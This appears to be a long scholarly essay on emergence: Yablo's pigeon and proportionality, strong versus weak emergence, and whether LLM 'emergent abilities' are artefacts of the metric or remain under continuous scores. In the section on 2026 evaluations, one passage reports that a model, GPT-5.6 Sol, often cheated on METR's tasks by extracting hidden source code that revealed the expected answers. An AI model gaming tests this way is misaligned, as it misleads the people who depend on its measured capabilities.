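Yablo's best-known example, from 1992, shows what a feature with fewer powers can contribute. *Proportionality* (2021), a Brains Blog post on James Woodward's book *Causation with a Human Face*, describes the example. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. Did she peck because it was red or because it was scarlet?

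The scarlet colour was certainly enough to make the bird respond, so the exclusion principle implies that redness would be irrelevant. That is absurd, because trainers had taught the bird to respond to red. Yablo argues that the principle fails when one candidate cause is, in a special sense, part of the other, because a whole does not make its own parts causally irrelevant. Redness is part of scarlet in this sense, since to be scarlet is to be red in a particular way, just as guzzling is drinking in a particular way.

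This only shows that redness is relevant. To argue that it is the *better* cause, Yablo uses a counterfactual version of screening off. One candidate cause $x$ screens off another, $y$, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had $x$ occurred without $y$. If the target had been crimson, which is red but not scarlet, Sophie would still have pecked, so redness screens off scarlet. If it had been blue, she wouldn't have pecked, so being coloured does not screen off redness.

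Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect if it includes enough to produce the effect and nothing superfluous. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet target. "Scarlet" is too specific to be the proportional cause, and "coloured" is not specific enough. The target's redness is the difference-maker, because the pigeon would still peck if the target were another shade of red but not if it were another colour.

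Redness still adds no extra force. The target's red surface is its scarlet surface, and it reflects light to Sophie's eye only once. A full list of the scarlet surface's effects on the eye would already include every effect of its redness. Redness counts as a distinct cause because it has only some of scarlet's powers, as in Wilson's weak schema.

Which property makes the difference also depends on the pigeon. Yablo imagines another bird that has learned to peck only at crimson. When it pecks at a crimson patch, the patch's redness is still relevant, but the bird would not have pecked at a scarlet patch. For this bird, crimson is the proportional cause. So one has to find out what the effect depends on, because a coarser description is not automatically better.

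### Does making a difference amount to causing?

Yablo requires causes to be proportional to their effects, which would mean that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck. This requirement is probably too strict. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober consider a quantity $Y$ that equals 6 when $X$ is 3 and also when $X$ is 22. If $X$ is 3, it seems true that this caused $Y$ to be 6, even though an $X$ of 22 would have had the same effect.

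The Brains Blog post treats the quality of a causal claim as a matter of degree. A claim can go wrong by stating a dependence that doesn't exist, as in "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured", or by leaving out one that does. "She pecked because it was scarlet" has the second fault, since it doesn't indicate that she would also have pecked at other reds. On this account, the scarlet claim is true but less good than the claim that she pecked because the target was red.

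Thomas Bontly objects that proportionality is at best a rule about helpful speech, so "red" is merely the better thing to say. The objection has some force, because people do pick causes to suit their listeners. But "red" is the better answer because of how Sophie would behave if someone repainted the target crimson or blue, and that does not depend on who is listening.

*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues against Yablo's analogy, on which thirst is to a brain state as red is to scarlet. One reason it gives is that specific shades of one colour exclude each other, while the physical states underlying a mental state do not. *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* also doubts that the analogy has the force Yablo claimed, but suggests a better idea, contrastive causation, on which a cause is always one thing rather than another. It made a difference to Sophie that the target was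 scarlet rather than blue, but not that it was scarlet rather than crimson. This preserves the lesson of the pigeon example without requiring mental states to be related to brain states as colours are to their shades.

Gallow, in *The Emergence of Causation*, defends higher-level causes from another direction. Let $C$ and $E$ be higher-level events and $c$ and $e$ the detailed physical events that make them up. A reductionist about causation holds that

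$$C \text{ caused } E \iff c \text{ caused } e$$

Gallow argues that this cannot be right, because causal relations are abundant among finely described events but scarce among coarsely described ones. In his example of Zimbabwe's hyperinflation, a sneeze in Harare would have shifted some air and soon changed the exact positions of countless molecules in shops and banks. The sneeze therefore influenced the finely described events that made up the hyperinflation, but nobody would say it caused the hyperinflation.

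Gallow calls his view causal emergentism, but it is weaker than the name suggests. He allows that every fact may reduce to facts about microphysics, and denies only that facts about higher-level causes reduce to facts about which detailed events caused which others. This is very close to what a weak emergentist needs.

Michael Strevens takes the opposite view. He holds that all causal relations are low-level, and that a claim such as "smoking caused the cancer" means that smoking is part of the causal explanation of the cancer. On this reading, redness explains the peck without causing it. Gallow and Strevens could agree about every experiment on Sophie and still disagree about whether redness causes the peck. Whether we say that a difference-maker has a causal role of its own therefore depends partly on our theory of causation. I will say that it has such a role, but I don't mean that it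 has any additional power.

### Is there any evidence for new powers?

Strong emergence would have testable consequences. If some arrangements of matter had fundamentally new powers, particles in those arrangements should sometimes move in ways that the sum of the known forces does not account for. Brian McLaughlin, whose 1992 survey gave the British emergentists their name, thought the idea coherent. Newton's law $F = ma$ relates a body's acceleration to the total force on it but does not limit how many kinds of force there are, and the Schrödinger equation is open-ended in a similar way. One could add a force that appears only in living cells without contradicting either. McLaughlin objected that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such new powers.

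Wilson thinks this is overstated. She points to beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Energy seemed to go missing, and physicists eventually posited a new fundamental interaction, the weak nuclear force. A nucleus has parts, so in her view scientists were willing to posit a fundamental interaction for a composite thing, and similar experiments could in principle support strong emergence elsewhere.

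The example shows that physicists will add a force to the list when they need one to explain the evidence. But it is a poor precedent for a force that belongs to a whole, because the weak force acts on individual particles. It even causes the decay of the muon, which has no parts.

David Yates offers a more ordinary candidate. A water molecule is bent at the oxygen atom, which gives it a positive and a negative side. This makes the molecule line up in an electric field and makes water liquid at room temperature. Yates argues that the bent shape gives the molecule a power that its underlying properties do not. Wilson replies that Yates's own account allows one to deduce the shape from the lower-level facts, as a step in explaining the rest. Needing to mention the shape in an explanation does not show that the shape has a power its base lacks. This reply seems right to me, and it applies to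 many other claims that a structure "does something new".

Failure of prediction now seems weaker evidence of new causal powers than it once did. Mill and Broad took it as a sign of something fundamentally new when the behaviour of a whole could not be found by adding up the behaviour of its parts or predicted from them. Wilson points out that people have since built systems that behave this way but clearly contain no new powers. One example is the Game of Life, whose rule determines the state of every cell at every step.

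Wilson defends the possibility of strong emergence but is cautious about where it occurs. She finds little support at present for strong emergence in complex systems without minds, and she rejects the leading arguments that consciousness is strongly emergent. She does, however, offer a new argument that free will is strongly emergent. So if McLaughlin was wrong, his mistake was limited to a small and heavily disputed area.

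### The collapse objection

A second objection would apply even if the experiments supported the emergentist. Suppose thirst did have a new power to move a hand. Thirst occurs whenever the right brain state does, so the brain state has the power to bring about thirst and, through it, the movement. The brain state therefore has the power to move the hand too. Any supposedly new power of the whole seems to belong to its base as well, which would rule out strong emergence. Broad faced a similar problem in deciding what to count among the properties of silver.

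One reply distinguishes having a power directly from having it indirectly. Someone who can hire a plumber can get a leak fixed, but it would be misleading to say they have a plumber's skills. Similarly, the brain state might be able to move the hand only through the thirst, which has the power directly.

Wilson's preferred reply treats powers as relative to the fundamental interactions behind them. Relative to the physical interactions alone, the brain state cannot move the hand as thirst can. If we include the new interaction, the brain state has the power too, but the interaction is still new, so the emergentist can accept the collapse and still point to something that physics had left out.

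In *Kim on Emergence* (2002), Sydney Shoemaker proposes that the parts themselves have "micro-latent" powers that they show only when they join the right kind of whole. On this view, a carbon atom in a rock has powers that it would show only as part of a brain.

It is hard to see how an experiment could distinguish a new power of the whole from a latent power of the parts, since both predict the same movements. Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong argue that a single power of the whole would at least give a simpler and more unified explanation. For most purposes, the choice matters less than the accounts' shared implication that predictions from the laws governing the parts in simpler arrangements would be wrong for the complex one.

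### Three grades of causal role

Putting these arguments together gives three grades of causal role that a feature of a whole can have.

The lowest is *no distinct causal role*. The feature may be just the base under another name, as thirst is for Kim, or it may have no effects. The R-pentomino's settling time of 1,103 generations belongs here because it has no effect on the cells, even though it is explanatorily novel by Bedau's standard.

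The next possibility is *a distinct role without a new power*. Redness has such a role in Sophie's case, and so does thirst if the weak emergentist is right. The evidence for a distinct role is that the effect stays the same when one varies the details but keeps the higher-level feature fixed, and changes when one changes the feature. Redness passes this test even though it takes no effort to deduce that a scarlet thing is red, so a feature can have a distinct role without much explanatory novelty.

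The highest of the three grades is *a fundamentally new power*. It corresponds to strong emergence on Wilson's schema, and only this grade counts as causal novelty. Establishing it would require showing that the parts, in their actual arrangement and under the laws that govern them elsewhere, do not suffice for what the whole does. Passing a test of difference-making cannot show this, because Sophie's behaviour would pass even if every peck had a sufficient physical cause.

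## Can the choice of metric make gradual progress look like a jump?

Wei and colleagues accepted that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady gains look like a jump, and the BIG-Bench paper had already reported that some jumps disappeared when answers received partial credit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gave a mathematical model of how this could happen and tested it on arithmetic, on published BIG-Bench scores and on networks that process images.

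### From single tokens to whole answers

The model starts from scaling laws. Suppose the average loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{b}$$

where $c$ and $b$ are positive constants. (The power law is only for illustration, and any smooth fall would do.) Since the loss on a token is $-\log p$, the probability of the correct token is

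$$p(N) = e^{-(c/N)^{b}}$$

This probability climbs smoothly towards 1 as $N$ grows.

Now suppose the correct answer is $L$ tokens long and a researcher gives credit only if every token is right. If each token has the same chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$. A more lenient researcher might count the wrong tokens instead, and would expect to find $L(1-p)$ of them. For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give these results:

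| Chance that each token is correct | Fully correct answers | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The second and third columns describe the same models giving the same answers. The share of fully correct answers goes up by about 0.02 percentage points when $p$ rises from 50% to 51%, but by almost 9 points when $p$ rises from 98% to 99%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by 0.1 in both cases. Someone looking only at the second column would see almost no early progress.

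The formula fits GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition well. The logarithm of $p^L$ is $-L$ times the loss, so the ratio of two models' losses on the answer tokens equals the ratio of the logarithms of their scores, whatever $L$ is. Scores of 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion therefore imply that this loss fell by a factor of about 11. A power law through those two points has $b \approx 0.93$ and predicts a score of about 0.6% at 6 billion parameters, and the models below that size did score less than 1%. This is a weak check, since a power law can go through any two such points and the third figure is only an upper limit. Still, the scores that made addition the standard example of a jump are compatible with a smooth curve.

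The same calculation shows a gap in the explanation. A scaling law describes the average loss over all kinds of text, and that average falls by far less than a factor of 11 when the number of parameters grows thirteenfold. The loss on the digits of sums must have fallen much faster. The scaling law doesn't imply that this loss should fall so fast, or that it should do so smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues assume smooth improvement on the tokens of the answer, so anyone who applies their explanation to a particular task has to check that the assumption holds there.

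### Thresholds, small tests and missing sizes

The exact-match score $p^L$ is steep in places but continuous in $p$, whereas a multiple-choice grade jumps. A model gets 1 if it gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, a continuous metric, is in this case the squared difference between 1 and that probability, so it only falls from 0.26 to 0.24 (lower is better).

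One question changing from wrong to right barely affects a benchmark with hundreds of questions, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, has a formula that helps to show when the average will jump too. Let $Z_s$ be a continuous underlying score at scale $s$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold for success. The benchmark then reports

$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

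Suppose that $Z_s$ varies between questions in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that its average is $a\log s + k$ for some constants $a$ and $k$. The share of correct answers rises from 16% to 84% as the average moves from one standard deviation below the threshold to one above it, which requires scale to increase by a factor of $e^{2\sigma/a}$. If the questions are about equally hard, $\sigma$ is small and the rise looks like a jump. A mixture of easy and hard questions spreads the same improvement over a much wider range of scales. A multiple-choice benchmark therefore jumps only if many of its questions cross the threshold at about the same scale.

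*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a jump in a pass-or-fail metric does not imply a jump in the underlying score. If the underlying score rises from 0 to 1 in arbitrarily small steps, one of those steps must cross the pass threshold, and the metric changes from fail to pass at that step. The proof does not rule out that the underlying score jumped too.

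All-or-nothing scoring also delays when an ability becomes visible. *Finite Certificates* considers answers with $k$ separate parts that must all be right. If the chance of an error in each part shrinks in proportion to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, where $\lambda$ is scale, the scale needed for success to show up grows by a factor of $k^{1/\alpha}$. With ten parts and $\alpha = 1/2$, that is a factor of 100. Someone could easily mistake this delay for the late arrival of an ability.

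Small test sets make the flat part of a curve look flatter than it is. Suppose a model gets 30% of the digits right in five-digit answers, three times the rate of blind guessing. By the formula, it will answer 0.24% of the questions completely correctly. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about 78% of the time, but on 10,000 questions it should get about 24 right. Schaeffer and colleagues give small test sets as a second source of apparent jumps. Their third is a shortage of large models, which was clearly a problem with the original GPT-3 series.

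### Arithmetic with the outputs held fixed

For their first test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. Under exact match, scores jumped as the models got larger when the answer had four or five digits.

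The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. On this metric, the model family improved steadily with size. Koyejo explained partial credit to Quanta Magazine, in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), as asking how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. The best feature of this design is that both metrics score the same outputs, so the difference between the two curves cannot come from the models.

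Next they generated more test questions. All four models now scored above chance even under exact match, so it was wrong to say the smaller ones had no ability on these tasks. They also compared answers of different lengths. As the answers got longer, exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically and the number of edits grew roughly in proportion to length, as $p^L$ and $L(1-p)$ predict. This is better evidence for the mathematical model than the smoother curves are, since partial credit would also smooth a curve under many other explanations.

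### The search through BIG-Bench

Other developers had not made their models available, so the second test used published results. BIG-Bench's creators had defined a score for how suddenly performance rises. If $y_i$ is the performance of the $i$-th model in order of size, the emergence score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(i_{\max}-i_{\min})\,(y_{\max}-y_{\min})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\left[(y_i-y_{i-1})^2\right]}}$$

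where $i_{\max}$ and $i_{\min}$ are the positions of the best and worst models. The top is the total change, with a positive sign if the best model is larger than the worst. The bottom is the typical step from one size to the next. A high score therefore means that a few steps account for most of the rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the abilities themselves appeared suddenly, the jumps should show up under every reasonable metric. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any. They also used a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 definition, had compiled by hand. The jumps on that list appeared under four metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps were under exact match or multiple-choice grading.

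The 92% figure is weaker evidence for an effect of the metric than it looks. Multiple-choice questions and short exact answers are among the most common formats for language benchmarks, so a large share of the jumps would appear in those formats even if the metric had no effect. The absence of jumps under other metrics is stronger evidence, because BIG-Bench often scores the same task by several metrics.

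Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They took tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice grading and switched to the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. But in their survey, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this comparison and report that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either. That leaves two tasks, which is too few to support a conclusion about BIG-Bench as a whole.

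Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that searching so many curves can turn up jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with around 40 metrics for each and around ten families of models, or about 88,000 combinations. (They put the total at around a million, apparently a slip.) If chance alone produced a convincing jump in one combination out of a thousand, a thorough search would find about 88.

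### Making vision networks jump

In the third test, the researchers tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small photographs. As the researchers widened the narrow layer, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly. They then invented a metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For certain cut-offs, this share stayed close to zero and then rose sharply as the layer widened.

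They also trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to recognise handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but the curve jumped when they gave a network credit only for classifying every character in a short sequence correctly. The same happened with networks that read handwritten digits, especially when the graph included only a few sizes. Stanford HAI, Stanford's AI research institute, notes that vision researchers do not normally use such harsh metrics, which may be why they had not reported emergent abilities.

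These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump. They are weaker evidence about what caused the jumps in language models, because the researchers chose metrics and cut-offs that would produce a jump.

### Uneven tokens and bent curves

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the chances of getting different tokens right are not independent. This matters less for exact match than for the count of wrong tokens. A language model writes one token at a time. If it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, its chance of writing the whole correct answer is exactly the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct token after the correct ones before it. This is true whether or not the tokens are independent. The count of wrong tokens is more affected because one early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the answer.

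A more serious problem, acknowledged in their appendix, is that the chance of an error is not constant. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and has a 0.8 chance of getting each token right on the other half. The average chance is 0.9, so the formula predicts that 35% of ten-token answers will be fully correct, but the actual share is 55%. Mixed difficulty raises the low part of the curve and tends to make the rise gentler than $p^L$. If scores still jump sharply on a benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty, the simple formula probably overstates how much of the jump is due to the metric.

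Berti and colleagues redrew the arithmetic curves and found that several still bend under token edit distance, including those for addition with four- and five-digit answers. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues claim a "qualitative" match with their mathematical model without testing it statistically. Both criticisms are fair. But the curves cover only four language models, so a bend could easily be noise. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, with no scores in between. It is therefore hard to establish either a jump or smooth improvement from these curves.

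Berti and colleagues also object that the graph of the larger test sets has a logarithmic vertical axis, which can hide a rise from under 10% to nearly 100%. They say the rise has not disappeared, and they are right. But under $p^L$ the logarithm of the score is $-L$ times the loss, so a logarithmic axis is a sensible way to check whether the loss was falling smoothly. An ordinary axis is better for showing how often a user would get a correct answer. The argument made by Schaeffer and colleagues does not require the steep rise in exact-match scores to disappear, since their formula predicts it.

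Some critics also suspected that the jumps came from the horizontal axis, which is logarithmic on most of these graphs. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, redrew one of the 2022 curves with a linear axis and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He accepts that testing models at more closely spaced sizes might show a smooth rise, but says that nobody could have predicted that rise from the flat part of the curve.

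Token edit distance is an odd way to mark arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the sum $4237 + 5487 = 9724$. A model that answers 2724 has made only one edit's worth of error, but its answer is 7,000 too small. The opposite can happen as well. If the correct answer is 10,000 and the model says 9,999, it is off by one and yet, with one token per digit, needs five edits. Edit distance would be a bad way to choose a calculator. Here, though, its job is to detect whether models were getting more of the digits right before they got whole answers right, and it can do that. (Wei defends exact match on the ground that only the right answer is useful, which is a separate issue from the cause of a steep curve.)

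### Where to draw the line for a jump

According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench analysis counted a curve as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. They consider this too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. The published BIG-Bench analysis gives the formula for the score but does not state a cut-off in its text, so it is hard to tell how much the result depended on one.

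Their example does little to support their case. Four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, so the steps are 5, 10 and 70 points. Dividing the total rise of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. That is below even the more lenient range they propose, though most people would call the last step a jump.

The main problem is the formula. Imagine five models that score 0%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 10%. The total rise is only 10 points, but the median step is 0.1, so the emergence score is 100. That is far higher than the score for a rise from 20% to 90%, even though the best of the five models still fails nine times out of ten. A very flat start raises the score more than a large improvement does, and a different cut-off would not fix that. Wei's hand-made list still supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, because it does not depend on the formula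 and also showed jumps under only a few metrics.

### How far the explanation extends

Schaeffer and colleagues toned down their claim. In the spring 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. By the NeurIPS conference later that year, they had changed this to "possibly responsible for some" of the claimed cases. They also say language models may well have genuine emergent abilities.

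Later papers do not always keep to the weaker claim. *CurveShift* (2026), a paper on measuring the progress of AI agents, cites them as showing that the jumps are largely artefacts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the metric explains some reported cases but not all. The second conclusion fits the evidence better, because the original experiments covered two arithmetic tasks and a few others, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tipping points that remain under continuous metrics.

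Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a different objection in Quanta Magazine. She said that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. The paper's model partly addresses this objection. Metrics that require many things to be right at once should rise late and steeply, and one could try to forecast the rise by measuring $p$ in small models, extrapolating it and raising it to the power $L$. But GPT-3's answers were re-scored after the largest model's results were already known, so the re-scoring does not show that such a forecast would succeed.

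### One model with several scores

Two results from 2026 show how much a score can depend on how researchers obtain it. Both compare different scores for the same model, so they concern measurement, not scale.

In June, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimated the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

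In the other case, the researchers changed the model's working conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, reports results for the model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, and Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra reached 99.9% with this second harness. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 96.7%, compared with 35.2% on the standard harness.

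This differs from rescoring GPT-3's sums because a harness can change what a model does as well as how it is marked, but the practical danger is similar. *CurveShift* cites work by Kapoor and colleagues in which the choice of supporting software changed scores as much as the choice of model did. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the gap is still very large but more than a third smaller than reported.

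## Do any jumps remain when the metric is changed?

Strict scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, but the models themselves could also change suddenly. Several later studies used continuous metrics to look for such changes, and some found them. How much these findings matter depends on what counts as sudden.

### Breaks and steep rises

A curve of scores against scale has a discontinuity, or break, if the score changes by at least some fixed amount across a point, however close together the models on either side of it are. On a continuous curve, the difference in score shrinks towards zero as the models get closer. A continuous curve can still be extremely steep. The function

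$$A(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(s-s_0)}}$$

rises from 12% to 88% as $s$ goes from $s_0 - 2/k$ to $s_0 + 2/k$. If $k$ is 1,000, that takes an interval of only 0.004, but there is no break anywhere.

No finite set of test results can distinguish a continuous rise from a jump, because a continuous curve and a broken one can both fit the same points. Testing more models can only narrow the range in which the rise happens. If a 48-billion-parameter model had filled the gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 series and scored 9% on three-digit addition, most of the rise to 80% would have to fit into a less than fourfold increase in size, but it might still be gradual.

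A network's output probabilities are continuous functions of its weights, and each training step changes the weights only slightly. Any sudden change within a single training run is therefore a steep rise, and only its steepness is in question.

### Phase transitions in finite systems

Physicists face the same problem with phase transitions, the term Wei and colleagues borrowed. Thermodynamics describes boiling as a break in quantities such as density. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, explain why statistical mechanics, which derives these quantities from the particles, gives no such break for a finite system. The quantities come from the free energy $F$, defined by

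$$e^{-F/kT} = \sum_s e^{-E(s)/kT}$$

where the sum runs over the possible states $s$ of the system, $E(s)$ is the energy of each state, $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. In a magnet made of finitely many atoms that each point up or down, the sum has finitely many terms. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and with any outside magnetic field, so the sum and its logarithm do too. A break can appear only in the limit of infinitely many atoms. (Butterfield and Bouatta call this a robust argument but not a rigorous theorem.)

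The change does get steeper as the system grows. Suppose an atom counts as $+1$ if it points up and $-1$ if it points down, and let $h$ be the strength of the outside field relative to the thermal energy. The average for one atom is $\tanh h$, which rises from $-0.76$ to $0.76$ as $h$ goes from $-1$ to $1$. If $N$ atoms always pointed the same way, the average would be $\tanh(Nh)$, so with a million atoms the same rise would occur as $h$ went from minus one millionth to plus one millionth. Real atoms are not locked together, but the change also gets steeper with size in the standard model of a magnet.

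As *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) points out, this means that in a finite system, water freezing differs only in degree from cold water becoming lukewarm. Real systems are finite and have phase transitions, so some part of the textbook definition must be wrong. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) suggests it is more plausible to deny that real phase transitions are mathematical breaks than to deny that they happen.

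A language model should therefore not have to show a strict break, since ice would fail the same test. A more reasonable test is how narrow the rise is and whether it stays narrow when partial progress earns credit. The parallel with physics is limited because a physicist can vary the field while keeping the number of atoms fixed, then repeat the experiment with more atoms to see whether the change sharpens. On a graph of ability against model size, size is already the horizontal axis, so it can't be varied separately in this way. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead defines emergence by the limit of infinite data, size and training, which real models can only approximate.

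### A tipping point in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* provides the best-known evidence that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, which gave roughly 60 to 70 copies per model, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of model size, the points for all three models fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time did about as well as a larger one with the same loss.

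On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU; C-Eval, a similar set of Chinese exam questions; and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

To check whether scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues applied two continuous metrics to MMLU and C-Eval. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which is 0.25 for someone guessing among four. The other was the Brier score, this time added up over all four options:

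$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$ on question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A perfect model scores 0. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 if A is correct on a quarter of the questions. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without getting any better at picking the correct option.

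The tipping point remained under both metrics. The Brier score fell before the loss reached 2.2, but until then it was no better than the 0.75 that guessing would score.

This also casts some doubt on the LaMDA results, in which jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores had been divided by the number of options, because one small model's score would otherwise be implausibly good. If so, a model that gave every option equal probability would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. The smooth early improvement would then come from models becoming less overconfident, not better at the tasks. The arithmetic results used a different metric, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

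A smooth curve can also be misleading. Du and colleagues cite work by Xia and colleagues in which the probability of the correct options rose steadily during training. The probability of the wrong options rose too, and the two diverged only near the end. A metric based only on the correct options would show steady progress even while the model could not distinguish them from the wrong ones.

### Bends, formats and the horizontal axis

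Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a break. They write that scores climb "gradually" once the loss is below 2.2, although Berti and colleagues describe the same improvement as abrupt. A bend is hard to locate exactly. The version of C-Eval that Du and colleagues used has 1,346 questions, so a score near 25% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and an early gain of one point could easily look like no gain. MMLU has 14,042 questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points, so much less progress could go undetected.

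The multiple-choice format might also explain the flat part. A model could know an answer but not yet connect it with the right letter, and both continuous metrics would then score it as if it were guessing. Du and colleagues have some evidence against this. Scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, which they attribute to the test being easier. GSM8K is not multiple-choice and has its tipping point at about the same loss, but they scored it only by whether the final answer was right.

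Plotting scores against loss gives dozens of closely spaced points from one training run, instead of one point per model. But it also changes what "emergent" means. Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. An ability could meet that definition without being limited to large models, because a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text.

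The scaling law connects the two axes. For a model with $N$ parameters and a fixed amount of training text, it is roughly

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no model can get below, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. A threshold in the loss therefore corresponds to a threshold in size. Switching between the axes can't create or remove a break, but it can make a rise look much steeper or gentler. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the loss at the tipping point is 0.5 above $L_\infty$. Lowering the loss by another 0.1 would then take about nine times as many parameters. A short stretch of one graph becomes a long stretch of the other.

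The value 2.2 also applies only to this training text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues checked their results against published figures for Meta's LLaMA models, but only on question answering and commonsense reasoning, which supports the link between loss and scores more than it supports the tipping point. Berti and colleagues mention work by Elhady and colleagues in which, after a shift in the kind of text, two models had the same average loss but very different abilities.

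### When facts compete for space

A result on memorising facts suggests one way a threshold in model size could arise. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on a mix of ordinary web text and short biographies of invented people, then asked for facts such as a person's birthplace. The smaller models remembered almost nothing. Past a certain size, accuracy quickly rose above 60%, and this threshold was lower when biographies made up more of the text.

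The same thing happened when Gu and colleagues kept model size fixed and varied the share of biographies. A 70-million-parameter model got almost nothing right when the share was between 10% and 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, even seeing each biography about 3,000 times did not help. The thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

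Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and does best to use it where it lowers the loss most. A simplified version shows what kind of curve to expect. Suppose every unit of capacity spent on biographies is equally useful, while each further unit spent on web text is less useful than the one before. Let $c$ be the amount of capacity at which another unit would be equally useful for either. The best use of a total capacity $M$ is to give the first $c$ units to web text and the next ones to biographies, until it has stored them all. If storing them all takes $S$ units, the capacity spent on biographies is

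$$m(M) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M \le c \\ M - c & \text{if } c < M < c + S \\ S & \text{if } M \ge c + S \end{cases}$$

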